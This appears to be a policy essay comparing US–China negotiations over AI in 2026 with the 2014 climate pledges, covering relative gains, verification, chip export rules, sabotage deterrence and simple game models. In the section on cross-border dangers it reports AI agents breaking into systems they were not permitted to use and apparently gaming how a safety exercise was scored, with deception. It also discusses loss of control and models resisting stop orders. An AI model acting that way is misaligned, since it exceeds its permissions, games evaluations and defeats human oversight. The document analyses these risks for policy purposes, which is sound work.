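In 2026 Washington and Beijing found it much harder to make a commitment on AI than Obama and Xi had with emissions in 2014. The usual explanation, that AI is a matter of security rivalry and emissions were not, holds up fairly well. Bargaining over AI is also harder because each side sees little of the other's AI work and the United States controls the chips that China most wants.

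### Gains compared with a rival

Political scientists distinguish a state's absolute gains from its relative gains, which are measured against a rival's. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to the United States and 16 to China. A US government that considers only its own gain will sign, but one that fears a stronger China will value the deal at less than 10 because China gains more.

In 1988 the American political scientist Joseph Grieco modeled a deal's value to a state as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. If a deal gives Washington a gain of 10 and Beijing a gain of 16, it is worth 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 to Washington when k is 0.5, and Washington still signs. When k is 2, the deal is worth −2, and Washington refuses it even though it would have left Washington better off. The higher k is on both sides, the closer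 negotiators have to come to an equal split. Grieco expected k to be higher between adversaries than between allies, because an adversary might use its gains to do harm.

In 2014 k, the weight each country gave to relative gains, was low. Cutting coal cleaned the air in Chinese cities whatever the United States did, and burning less of it in power stations did not weaken either country's military. The two countries disagreed over cost and trade. American senators had worried since 1997 that factories would move to countries without emissions limits. That is also a worry about relative gains, but governments can offset a commercial loss. The European Union, for example, has since legislated a charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel and cement.

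Emissions are a by-product that no government wants for its own sake. Obama could accept a later peak for China because the extra Chinese emissions gave Beijing no leverage over the United States.

### The lead in AI as a source of power

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), Trump responded that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China".

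Bessent had applied the same reasoning to the talks themselves in May, when he called it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said the two countries could hold "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead" (Lawder, 2026; *China Economy*, 2026), and he doubted that there would be any if China were ahead.

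Beijing could conclude from this that the talks will last only as long as China stays behind. It could also conclude that the United States will use them to set the rules, since Bessent also planned to write "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI safety and then "roll those out to the world". A country whose safety tests become the world's standard may gain influence and sell more of its models, whereas the technical guidelines for counting emissions gave no country much influence.

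Chinese leaders talk less about winning. In Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) ranked AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all* reports that he also said AI's development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". China is behind in AI, so it has good reason to ask for openness.

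China's policy at home is more competitive. In January Xi urged a "whole-of-nation" effort to develop Chinese technology, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). Beijing has set aside two trillion yuan (about $295 billion) over five years for a national network of data centres. That is roughly $59 billion a year, compared with the $725 billion that large American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026, although the two figures do not cover the same things. Chinese officials have discussed with companies such as Alibaba whether to restrict foreign access to their best models, and Washington has pressed American companies to do the same.

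Security rivalry makes a cap on computing power harder to negotiate than emissions targets. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States has about five times as much compute for advanced AI as China. If both countries froze their compute at current levels, China would be agreeing to remain at a fifth of American capacity. If both accepted a ceiling at China's level, the United States would give up four-fifths of its own. Obama and Xi got past a similar inequality in emissions by choosing different targets and dates. That would not work for a cap on compute, because the two countries are competing over the gap itself.

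### What outsiders can see

Most carbon dioxide emissions come from fuels that people mine, ship, tax and sell, so there are records of these fuels. Analysts estimate emissions by multiplying the amount of each fuel burned by its carbon content. Burning a tonne of ordinary power-station coal releases roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide. Analysts can check their estimates against trade figures and electricity output, and satellites can show which large plants are running.

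Emissions estimates can be wrong. Weeks before the Paris conference, it emerged that China's statisticians had raised their estimates of coal use in some recent years by as much as 17%. But China had promised only when its emissions would peak, not how high the peak would be, and an error that stays about the same size from year to year does not change the date of the peak.

Outsiders can find a large AI data centre from the air and estimate its electricity use, but they cannot see what its chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers or pick videos for a social media feed. American officials faced this problem when they wrote their latest chip rule. The rule excludes computing that companies use only for commercial recommendation systems, but anyone who claims the exclusion must submit a filing, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote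 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Counting a country's chips would not show how capable its models are either. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek used limited hardware so efficiently that its R1 model outperformed several leading American models with a fraction of the compute. It is also hard to know where the chips are. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

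The least visible part of AI development is what companies and governments do with models they have not released. The public learned what Claude Mythos could do because Anthropic decided to announce it. A military laboratory with a similar model would probably have said nothing.

Governments could ask developers to disclose more, but that could expose sensitive information, whereas a steelworks gives away few secrets when it reports its coal use for an emissions inventory. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants American and Chinese experts to compare how they test models for extreme risks. But he would forbid them to explain how they get models to reveal sensitive data, or to share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. An American tester could therefore tell Chinese counterparts that a model had passed, and perhaps describe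 the kind of test, but could not give them the questions they would need to repeat it.

Amodei has proposed that AI companies report incidents, follow safety practices and let outside evaluators work inside them, and he has said that Anthropic will do so whatever others decide. These evaluators would see some of what is now hidden, but Beijing and Washington would each have to trust evaluators working inside the other country's companies.

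### Chip controls in the bargaining

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. According to Singer, the Chinese officials at the 2024 Geneva talks mainly wanted those controls lifted. An obvious compromise would be "chips for safety", in which Washington eases the controls and Beijing promises stronger safety measures in return.

Singer thinks the United States should reject that trade, as it did in 2024, though he does not argue the point at length. A chip remains useful for years after delivery and its owner can train anything on it, while a promise to test models carefully is hard to check and easy to drop. The United States would give up something lasting before it knew whether China was keeping its promise, and it would narrow the lead that Bessent thinks makes the talks possible.

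On the other hand, if the controls are losing value, Washington might do better to trade them soon. Brundage and Werner, who favour cooperation, think the controls only delay China's progress. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who oppose cooperation, cite estimates in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that Western control over key parts of the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. But they conclude that Washington should enforce the controls more strictly while they still work.

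Washington has already approved some chip sales to China without such a trade. During the Beijing summit in May, according to Lawder, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Bessent, who was discussing guardrails that week, said he knew nothing about the clearances and that the Commerce Department decided such matters.

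#### The rule of 16 November 2026

By November the Treasury was directly involved in chip policy. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, who leads the Treasury, is also the main American voice on the SI Dialogue.

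Earlier controls dealt with where chips went. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of chip speed. An H200 rates just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a leading training cluster. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because American officials think the risk of diversion to China is high there.

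Brundage and Werner expect the two powers to verify AI commitments by tracking compute use. The rule sets up part of such a system by requiring suppliers to keep records of a data centre's customers and who owns them, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. But Washington designed the rule to hold China back. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that any compute records they handed over to prove good faith would help American officials find and close more gaps in their controls.

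Beijing objected at once. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. Yet Xi greeted Trump warmly, and the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI.

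In the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Chinese officials blamed the curbs on divisions inside the administration and saw Trump as their best chance of stopping more. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, warned against "excessive illusions", because summits would not change the American decision to compete.

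The AI understanding survived the dispute, but it had not yet required major concessions from either side. Chinese officials have also begun to link their complaints to it. In October, Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's Commerce Ministry condemned the order and, in the same statement, urged the United States to "make good use of" the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

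The US and China also had trade disputes during their climate talks. In December 2014, a month after the joint announcement, the US Commerce Department ruled in favour of new duties on Chinese solar panels, and the two governments kept working towards the Paris Agreement. The duties reduced Chinese manufacturers' sales but did not stop China from building solar farms at home. A US restriction on chip exports to China, by contrast, directly limits what China can do in AI.

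### Fears of cheating and delay

Dodge and Hochberg make the sceptics' case bluntly. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They give two reasons why China would want arms control for AI. The first is that China intends to cheat, since American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. The second is that China is behind, so anything that slows everyone down helps it catch up.

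They add that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this passage, working from a conversation with one of them. The point is therefore an argument they adopted rather than a finding from their own research, though it may still be right.

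The point about inspection is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what models can do, but the claim about American compliance is weaker. The climate record suggests that the United States can let a commitment lapse without cheating. It missed its 2025 target and twice left the Paris Agreement, as the agreement's rules allow. China is close to keeping its pledges, but they required little beyond its existing plans, so its record does not show that it would keep a promise that weakened its position against a rival.

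Delay is a reasonable worry about some rules but not others. If both countries had to stop at a certain level of capability, the leader would reach it first and wait while the other caught up, whereas requiring both to run the same tests before releasing a model would delay them by a similar amount.

Chinese doubts partly mirror these. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a deputy director of Tsinghua University's security studies centre, describes a widespread belief in China that American talk of AI safety hides an intention to contain the country. Xiao writes that even where the two governments agree about the risk, each first asks whether a proposal would help the other side. Because AI is opaque and changes quickly, neither can easily verify the other's intentions.

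Xiao also writes that Western officials tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while Chinese officials more often treat trust as a precondition. This difference matters most to the weaker party, because if China opened its laboratories and data centres first, it would show a stronger rival where it was behind, with no assurance of getting chips or anything else in return.

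Xiao nevertheless favours limited cooperation on technical risks, such as sharing information about system failures and keeping a channel open in a crisis. This would be meant to make miscalculation less likely, even if the two governments do not yet trust each other.

### Bargains between rivals

Concern about relative gains does not by itself prevent a deal. American opponents of climate deals also feared losing ground to competitors, and Obama and Xi still reached an agreement. But that fear was commercial, so their success is weak evidence that rivals can overcome a military one.

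The Cold War is a better test of whether security rivals can reach agreements. Brundage and Werner note that the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control agreements and set up a hotline while competing for nuclear superiority. In their first agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, the United States accepted fewer land-based launchers than the Soviet Union, 1,054 against about 1,600, because it was ahead in bombers and in missiles that carried several warheads. Congress disliked the unequal limits and, at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, asked that future treaties not leave the United States with lower levels. Negotiators could balance one weapon against another because they could count launchers by satellite.

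Agreements on things that nobody could count did worse. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in laboratories that looked civilian. Like biological weapons, AI is harder to count than missiles.

Better verification can change that over time. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Brundage and Werner recommend as a model. It helped the two governments ratify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. In a comparable exercise for AI, each country's experts might use chip and power records from an agreed site to try to work out whether a training run had taken place. Each side would need to choose a data centre it was willing to show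 the other.

### Parallel pledges and what they leave out

Parallel pledges, which Obama and Xi used in 2014, mostly avoid the problem of verification because neither government relies on the other. They also avoid the argument over relative gains because neither gives anything up for the other's benefit.

The 2014 pledges were useful to other governments partly because outsiders could check them. Whether outsiders could check similar AI pledges depends on what those pledges cover.

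| Possible parallel pledge | What outsiders could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious AI incidents to their own government | Whether a law exists and what it requires | Incidents that no victim noticed |
| Companies must test models for dangerous abilities before release | Published test reports, and the released model itself | Models that companies use only internally |
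| People decide on major military operations | Published military doctrine | What commanders do in practice |
| Each country limits the compute in a single training run | Large sites and their electricity use, roughly | The purpose of the computing, and rented or smuggled chips |

A pledge to test AI models before release comes closest to the 2014 announcement. Researchers can download open-weight models and buy access to most of the others, so a laboratory in Britain or India could repeat some of the tests and report anything a company had missed. The two governments could publish the same list of dangers to test for and a date by which their companies had to comply. Other countries could then adopt the list or ask suppliers for the test results.

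A testing pledge would cover less than the American climate target, which applied to the whole economy, because it would leave out unreleased models and military systems, where the fear of falling behind is greatest. It also wouldn't slow either country's research much. In 2014, China's own interest in cleaner air also reduced the harm to everyone else. In AI, a government's interest in avoiding accidents may lead it to test more carefully, but its interest in staying ahead pushes it to go faster.

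The parallel approach therefore keeps part of the 2014 model. Each government could publish rules for products already on the market, but those rules would not limit the competition itself. Even this requires each government to have a policy to announce, as Obama did with his power-plant rules. In September 2026, by contrast, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. David Sacks, co-chair of his science and technology council, told the companies asking for a slowdown to go ahead without waiting for anyone's permission.

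## Whether both countries face the same danger from AI

Even rivals have a reason to hold back if each expects to suffer from what the other does, as with nuclear weapons, or from what both do together, as with climate change. Strategists call this mutual vulnerability, and people disagree about whether AI creates either kind.

### Nuclear weapons and emissions

In *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Perkovich (2022) proposed a definition of mutual nuclear vulnerability because neither Washington nor Beijing had one. Two countries are mutually vulnerable if neither can physically stop the other from doing damage that outweighs the value of whatever they are fighting over. A government might accept losing an air base to win a war over an island, but not losing its largest cities.

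Perkovich expects the United States and China to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles for the foreseeable future, because each can afford enough of them to overwhelm the other's defences. He urged Washington to acknowledge this openly. Opponents replied that doing so would embolden China and frighten American allies. Mutual vulnerability can therefore make both governments careful even if neither declares it.

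A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whether it comes from Ohio or Shanxi, so each country suffers from the world's total emissions, including its own, and cannot aim its emissions at a rival. The harm builds up over decades and falls hardest on hot and low-lying countries with little money to adapt, but climate change also harms the United States and China. In the 2014 joint announcement, Obama and Xi stated that it was already harming economies around the world, including their own.

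A nuclear-armed state is safe as long as its rival chooses not to attack, and its ability to strike back influences that choice. A state's own emissions are part of the climate danger it faces, so it gains a little from cutting them even if no other state does.

### The hope of winning

A state that reached much more capable AI first might expect to escape vulnerability altogether. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a "decisive strategic advantage" as a position so strong that even nuclear-armed rivals could not seriously resist. They doubt that any country will get so far ahead. But a government that believed such an advantage was possible would see AI as a way out of the nuclear standoff and its rival's progress as the main danger.

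*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a post on a personal blog, uses game theory to explain why waiting might not bring the two sides together on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. With climate change, each country does best in the short run by polluting while others cut their emissions. Over decades, the damage visibly accumulates, and governments that deal with one another repeatedly can punish cheating, until each country prefers that all show restraint.

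An early lead in AI may grow, the contest may end in a single round, and neither country can see most of the other's safety failures. Governments could race to win even if they are wrong about how much winning is worth.

A state might also expect to limit the damage that AI accidents do at home. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines scenarios in which such accidents are a normal part of using the technology. He finds that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge. He recommends better preparation, which is sensible whatever the rival does. But a government could also conclude that accidents will hurt its rival more, which would give it less reason to prevent them worldwide.

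In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that the winner of the race would dominate. They suggest that a decisive advantage may require a very long lead, such as being at capability level 30 when the rival is at level 15, and that a lead of one level may bring little. A rival could also close the gap by stealing the leading model. They report that experts generally put AI companies at security level two or three, on a scale where level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers.

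The usual reply is that AI systems may soon improve themselves so quickly that a small lead becomes a very large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the developer more likely to lose control of the result, and then no government would have the advantage. If they are right, a country that tried to win through rapid self-improvement would be taking the fastest route but also putting itself in the most danger.

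Their doubts about how much a country would gain by winning an AI race make racing less attractive, but those doubts alone do not show that both countries face the same danger. If the gains were small and accidents harmed only the country where they happened, AI would be an ordinary industrial competition.

### Dangers that cross borders

The argument for a common danger relies mostly on misuse by terrorists and criminals, accidental attacks, and loss of control. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, warns in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that terrorist groups could use AI to paralyse infrastructure or to design biological weapons that evade detection. Such a group could attack either country, whichever country's company had built the model, and an epidemic would spread across borders.

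Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people cannot stop it. Of the dangers from AI, this one most resembles climate change, because a state's own project would endanger that state along with everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that even a country's allies would have good reason to worry about such a project. But scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air, whereas nobody has observed a catastrophic loss of control, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is.

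There is more evidence for accidental attacks. The main evidence is two break-ins by OpenAI agents in 2026, at Hugging Face in July and later at the Australian health data portal, which VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July break-in and reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their safety exercise was scored.

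These incidents show that AI agents can enter systems they have no permission to use, even when no one has told them to attack. OpenAI is one of the most experienced developers, so the problem is not limited to careless newcomers.

The break-ins are much weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe that would harm both powers. The agents in July appear to have used forbidden means to get a good result in a test, which is far from being a system that people cannot shut down. The public accounts describe intrusions and deception, but no damage close to that of a war or an epidemic. A government that hopes to contain accidents could even find some encouragement in the break-ins, since people discovered both and the organisations survived.

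Both cases also involved an American company's agents, and neither victim in VOA's account was Chinese, so officials in Beijing could treat the cases as a warning about American carelessness. Two break-ins are also too few to estimate the probability of something thousands of times worse, especially when outsiders do not know how many agents ran without causing trouble.

A small accident could still become a large danger if the other government misunderstood it. Xiao points out in *Beyond the AI Race* that a malfunctioning system might look like a coordinated attack, and that AI's speed would leave officials less time to find out which it was. The two countries share this danger as they share the danger of nuclear war, because the harm would come from retaliation and would be greatest between two well-armed states that distrust each other. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on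 could reduce the danger even if Washington and Beijing never agreed about loss of control.

### The proposal for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using a vulnerability that AI projects already have. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

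"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case. They could start by spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then attack data centres with malware, and as a last resort bomb them. A government that expected this response would not try to gain sole control.

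Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it requires both sides to stand ready to strike first, whereas peace then held because neither side could do so without suffering retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say it needs neither retaliation nor certainty about who carried out the sabotage.

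#### Whether a threat would be believable

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks the threat to attack AI sites is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of them in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

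Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states do not need to destroy a whole industry. The most advanced projects depend on enormous data centres that are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat, on companies with poor security, and on a fragile chip supply chain. They are probably right that a serious attack could delay one project, but it is less clear how often a state could do this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that victims learn to defend against each method after it is used, until sabotage stops working.

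It also argues that developers would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but not so much that a rival government could no longer monitor and interfere with the project. A company that improved its defences against thieves could therefore unsettle the balance between the two states.

#### When to strike

AI improves in many small steps, none as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China would act if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human involvement. They also argue that a red line can work without being exact. For example, countries have not tested how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response.

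But companies already use AI for part of their research, and a foreign intelligence service would have to distinguish a company that uses it for most of that work from one that uses it for all of it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of how badly outsiders can misjudge progress. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them when it came out in January 2025. A government could miss a real breakthrough in the same way. It could also mistake a large chip purchase meant only to expand a cloud service for a bid for superintelligence, and attack without cause.

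Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make any race dangerous, with or without their proposal. This is their best argument, because governments that feared a rival's AI project would probably consider sabotage anyway, and it would be better to discuss beforehand what might provoke it. They also hope that the threat of sabotage would push both sides towards inspections.

The mutual sabotage proposal still cannot give the two countries the common danger that an agreement needs. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, deterrence would work only if both governments already believed that advanced AI was either extremely dangerous or decisive. A government that thought its rival was bluffing would keep developing it. Mutual sabotage would also add a risk of war to the existing risks from AI.

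### An illustrative game

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much depends on what each government believes. Two states each choose whether to race or to hold back. A state that races alone gains 10, and its rival loses 10. If both race, these gains and losses cancel out. Each state that races also adds a probability p of an accident in which both states lose 100, so it lowers both states' expected results by 100p.

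If its rival holds back, a state gets 10 − 100p by racing and 0 by holding back. If its rival races, the state gets −200p by racing and −10 − 100p by holding back. In both cases, it gets 10 − 100p more by racing than by holding back. So whatever its rival does, a state does better by racing when p is below 10% and by holding back when p is above 10%.

| Probability added by each racer | Result for a state racing alone | Result for its rival | Result for each if both race | Result for each if both hold back |
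|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5 | −15 | −10 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 15% | −5 | −25 | −30 | 0 |

At 5%, both states race and lose 10 each, although both would be better off if neither raced. A promise to hold back would not solve this, because each could gain 5 by breaking it while the other kept its word. They would need a way to check compliance and punish violations. At 15%, each holds back out of self-interest, so parallel pledges can work, with the two governments announcing what they already want to do.

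Racing harms the two states together at any probability of an accident above zero, because one state's gain is the other's loss and an accident hurts both. When that probability, p, is between 0 and 10%, they race anyway, because each considers only its own expected loss of 100p and ignores the equal loss it imposes on its rival. Countries make the same calculation when they emit carbon dioxide.

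The 10% threshold comes from dividing the gain from racing, 10, by the state's own loss in an accident, 100. A state that expected to limit its own loss to 40 would race until p reached 25%. Concern about relative gains also raises the threshold. A weight of 0.5 in Grieco's formula would raise it to 20%, because an accident that hurts both sides equally does not change who is ahead.

#### Adding the threat of sabotage

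Suppose a rival would stop half of all attempts to race before they succeeded or caused an accident. At p = 5%, the expected gain from racing alone falls from 5 to 2.5 but stays positive, so the state still races. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes the same objection to MAIM, arguing that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged.

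The threat would deter the state only if it lost something extra when an attempt failed. If it also lost 6 in wasted spending whenever its rival stopped it, its expected result would be 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and it would hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on costs of this kind, such as the money a racing state would have to spend on protecting its data centres.

#### Different estimates

Suppose the first state puts p at 5% and the second puts it at 15%. The first races and expects to gain 5. The second expects to lose 25 if it holds back and 30 if it joins the race, so it holds back. The more worried state would give up something worth, say, 10 to make the other stop, and the less worried one should accept anything worth more than 5.

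Such a bargain would be hard to reach. A state that had only fallen behind would want its rival to stop and would claim to be afraid of AI, just as a frightened state would. The rival therefore has a reason to discount such warnings, even if they are sincere.

The two governments have differed in roughly this way. Four people who attended the 2024 talks in Geneva told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. This account may favour the American side, but it fits the Chinese suspicions that Xiao has described.

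Trust also matters more than in the simple game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use different payoffs, in which a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but does better to race if its rival is racing. They start from a game in which racing is always the better choice, then lower the value of both states racing because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone because it may not bring dominance. Each state's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do.

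A joint announcement could be very useful in that situation because it would give each government a reason to expect restraint from the other. In the first game, where p is 5%, the same announcement would change nothing.

### Evidence that could change the estimates

Beliefs in both capitals did change in the spring of 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that the US administration had shown little interest in AI talks, but alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos led it to consider an emergency channel with Beijing. Sputnik reports that by November Bessent was saying the SI Dialogue was meant to protect both countries.

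But Mythos alarmed officials largely because it looked like a powerful cyberweapon, and a government that fears a weapon may also want to have it first. In the game, if such a model raises a government's estimate of p from 5% to 15% and its estimate of the gain from racing from 10 to 20, racing alone is worth 20 − 15 = 5, the same as before. Evidence that AI is powerful therefore does not necessarily favour restraint. For that, governments would have to learn that the state building a system could not rely on controlling it.

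#### The climate precedent

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did much of the work of establishing shared beliefs about climate change. Scientists review published studies for the panel, which does no research of its own, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. The panel judged it likely (a probability of at least 66%) in 2001, very likely (at least 90%) in 2007 and extremely likely (at least 95%) in 2013 that human activity had caused most of the recent warming.

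Line-by-line approval is slow and tends to make the wording cautious, but it also makes the findings hard to disown. American and Chinese delegates had both approved the finding that humans influence the climate, so in 2014 Obama and Xi could state that scientists had made this clear, without either having to accept the other's experts.

The IPCC was only one cause of the 2014 deal. Its first report came out in 1990, and the two governments spent most of the next 24 years arguing over who should act. China also wanted cleaner air for reasons that had little to do with the panel. A shared assessment removed one excuse for delay but did not settle how to divide the costs.

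An AI equivalent of the IPCC would have less time and weaker evidence. The IPCC can draw on decades of public temperature records, while much of the evidence about advanced AI belongs to companies and concerns systems that may be out of date within a year. The new UN scientific panel on AI could review the public evidence, but the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026, so American officials may be slow to accept its findings.

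#### What a shared assessment could measure

American and Chinese experts could start by running the same experiments on the same open-weight model, each in their own laboratories, so neither side would have to reveal secrets. They could measure how often the model left the systems it was allowed to use, hid its actions from its supervisors or resisted an order to stop. If the results matched, officials in each country would find it much harder to dismiss the other's findings as a trap. Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best private ones, however, so the results would apply only indirectly to the systems that matter most.

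The two governments could also build up a record of accidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the planned alert channel would cover serious incidents involving either country's models. If companies also reported minor break-ins, and how many agents had run without causing any, experts could estimate the rate of break-ins. Changes in that rate as models improved would show whether developers were getting better at keeping agents under control. The rate would not give the probability of a catastrophe, which may have causes that small accidents do not share.

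Evidence about containment would help a state estimate the other part of the threshold, the loss it expects to suffer. Each country could run exercises in which hospitals, banks and power companies tried to recover from an attack by AI agents. A government that found it could not restore its own networks quickly would have less reason to think an accident would mainly hurt its rival. It would probably want to keep the details secret, but it could act on the result without publishing it.

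None of this would persuade a government that expected the winner to take everything. If it put the gain from racing at 50, it would race until p reached 50%, and the record of accidents is unlikely to support an estimate that high. Evidence about the size of the gain might be more persuasive. If experts on both sides found that rivals usually matched a leading model within months, through their own research or theft, the government might lower its estimate. With the gain at 5, it would hold back once p passed 5%.
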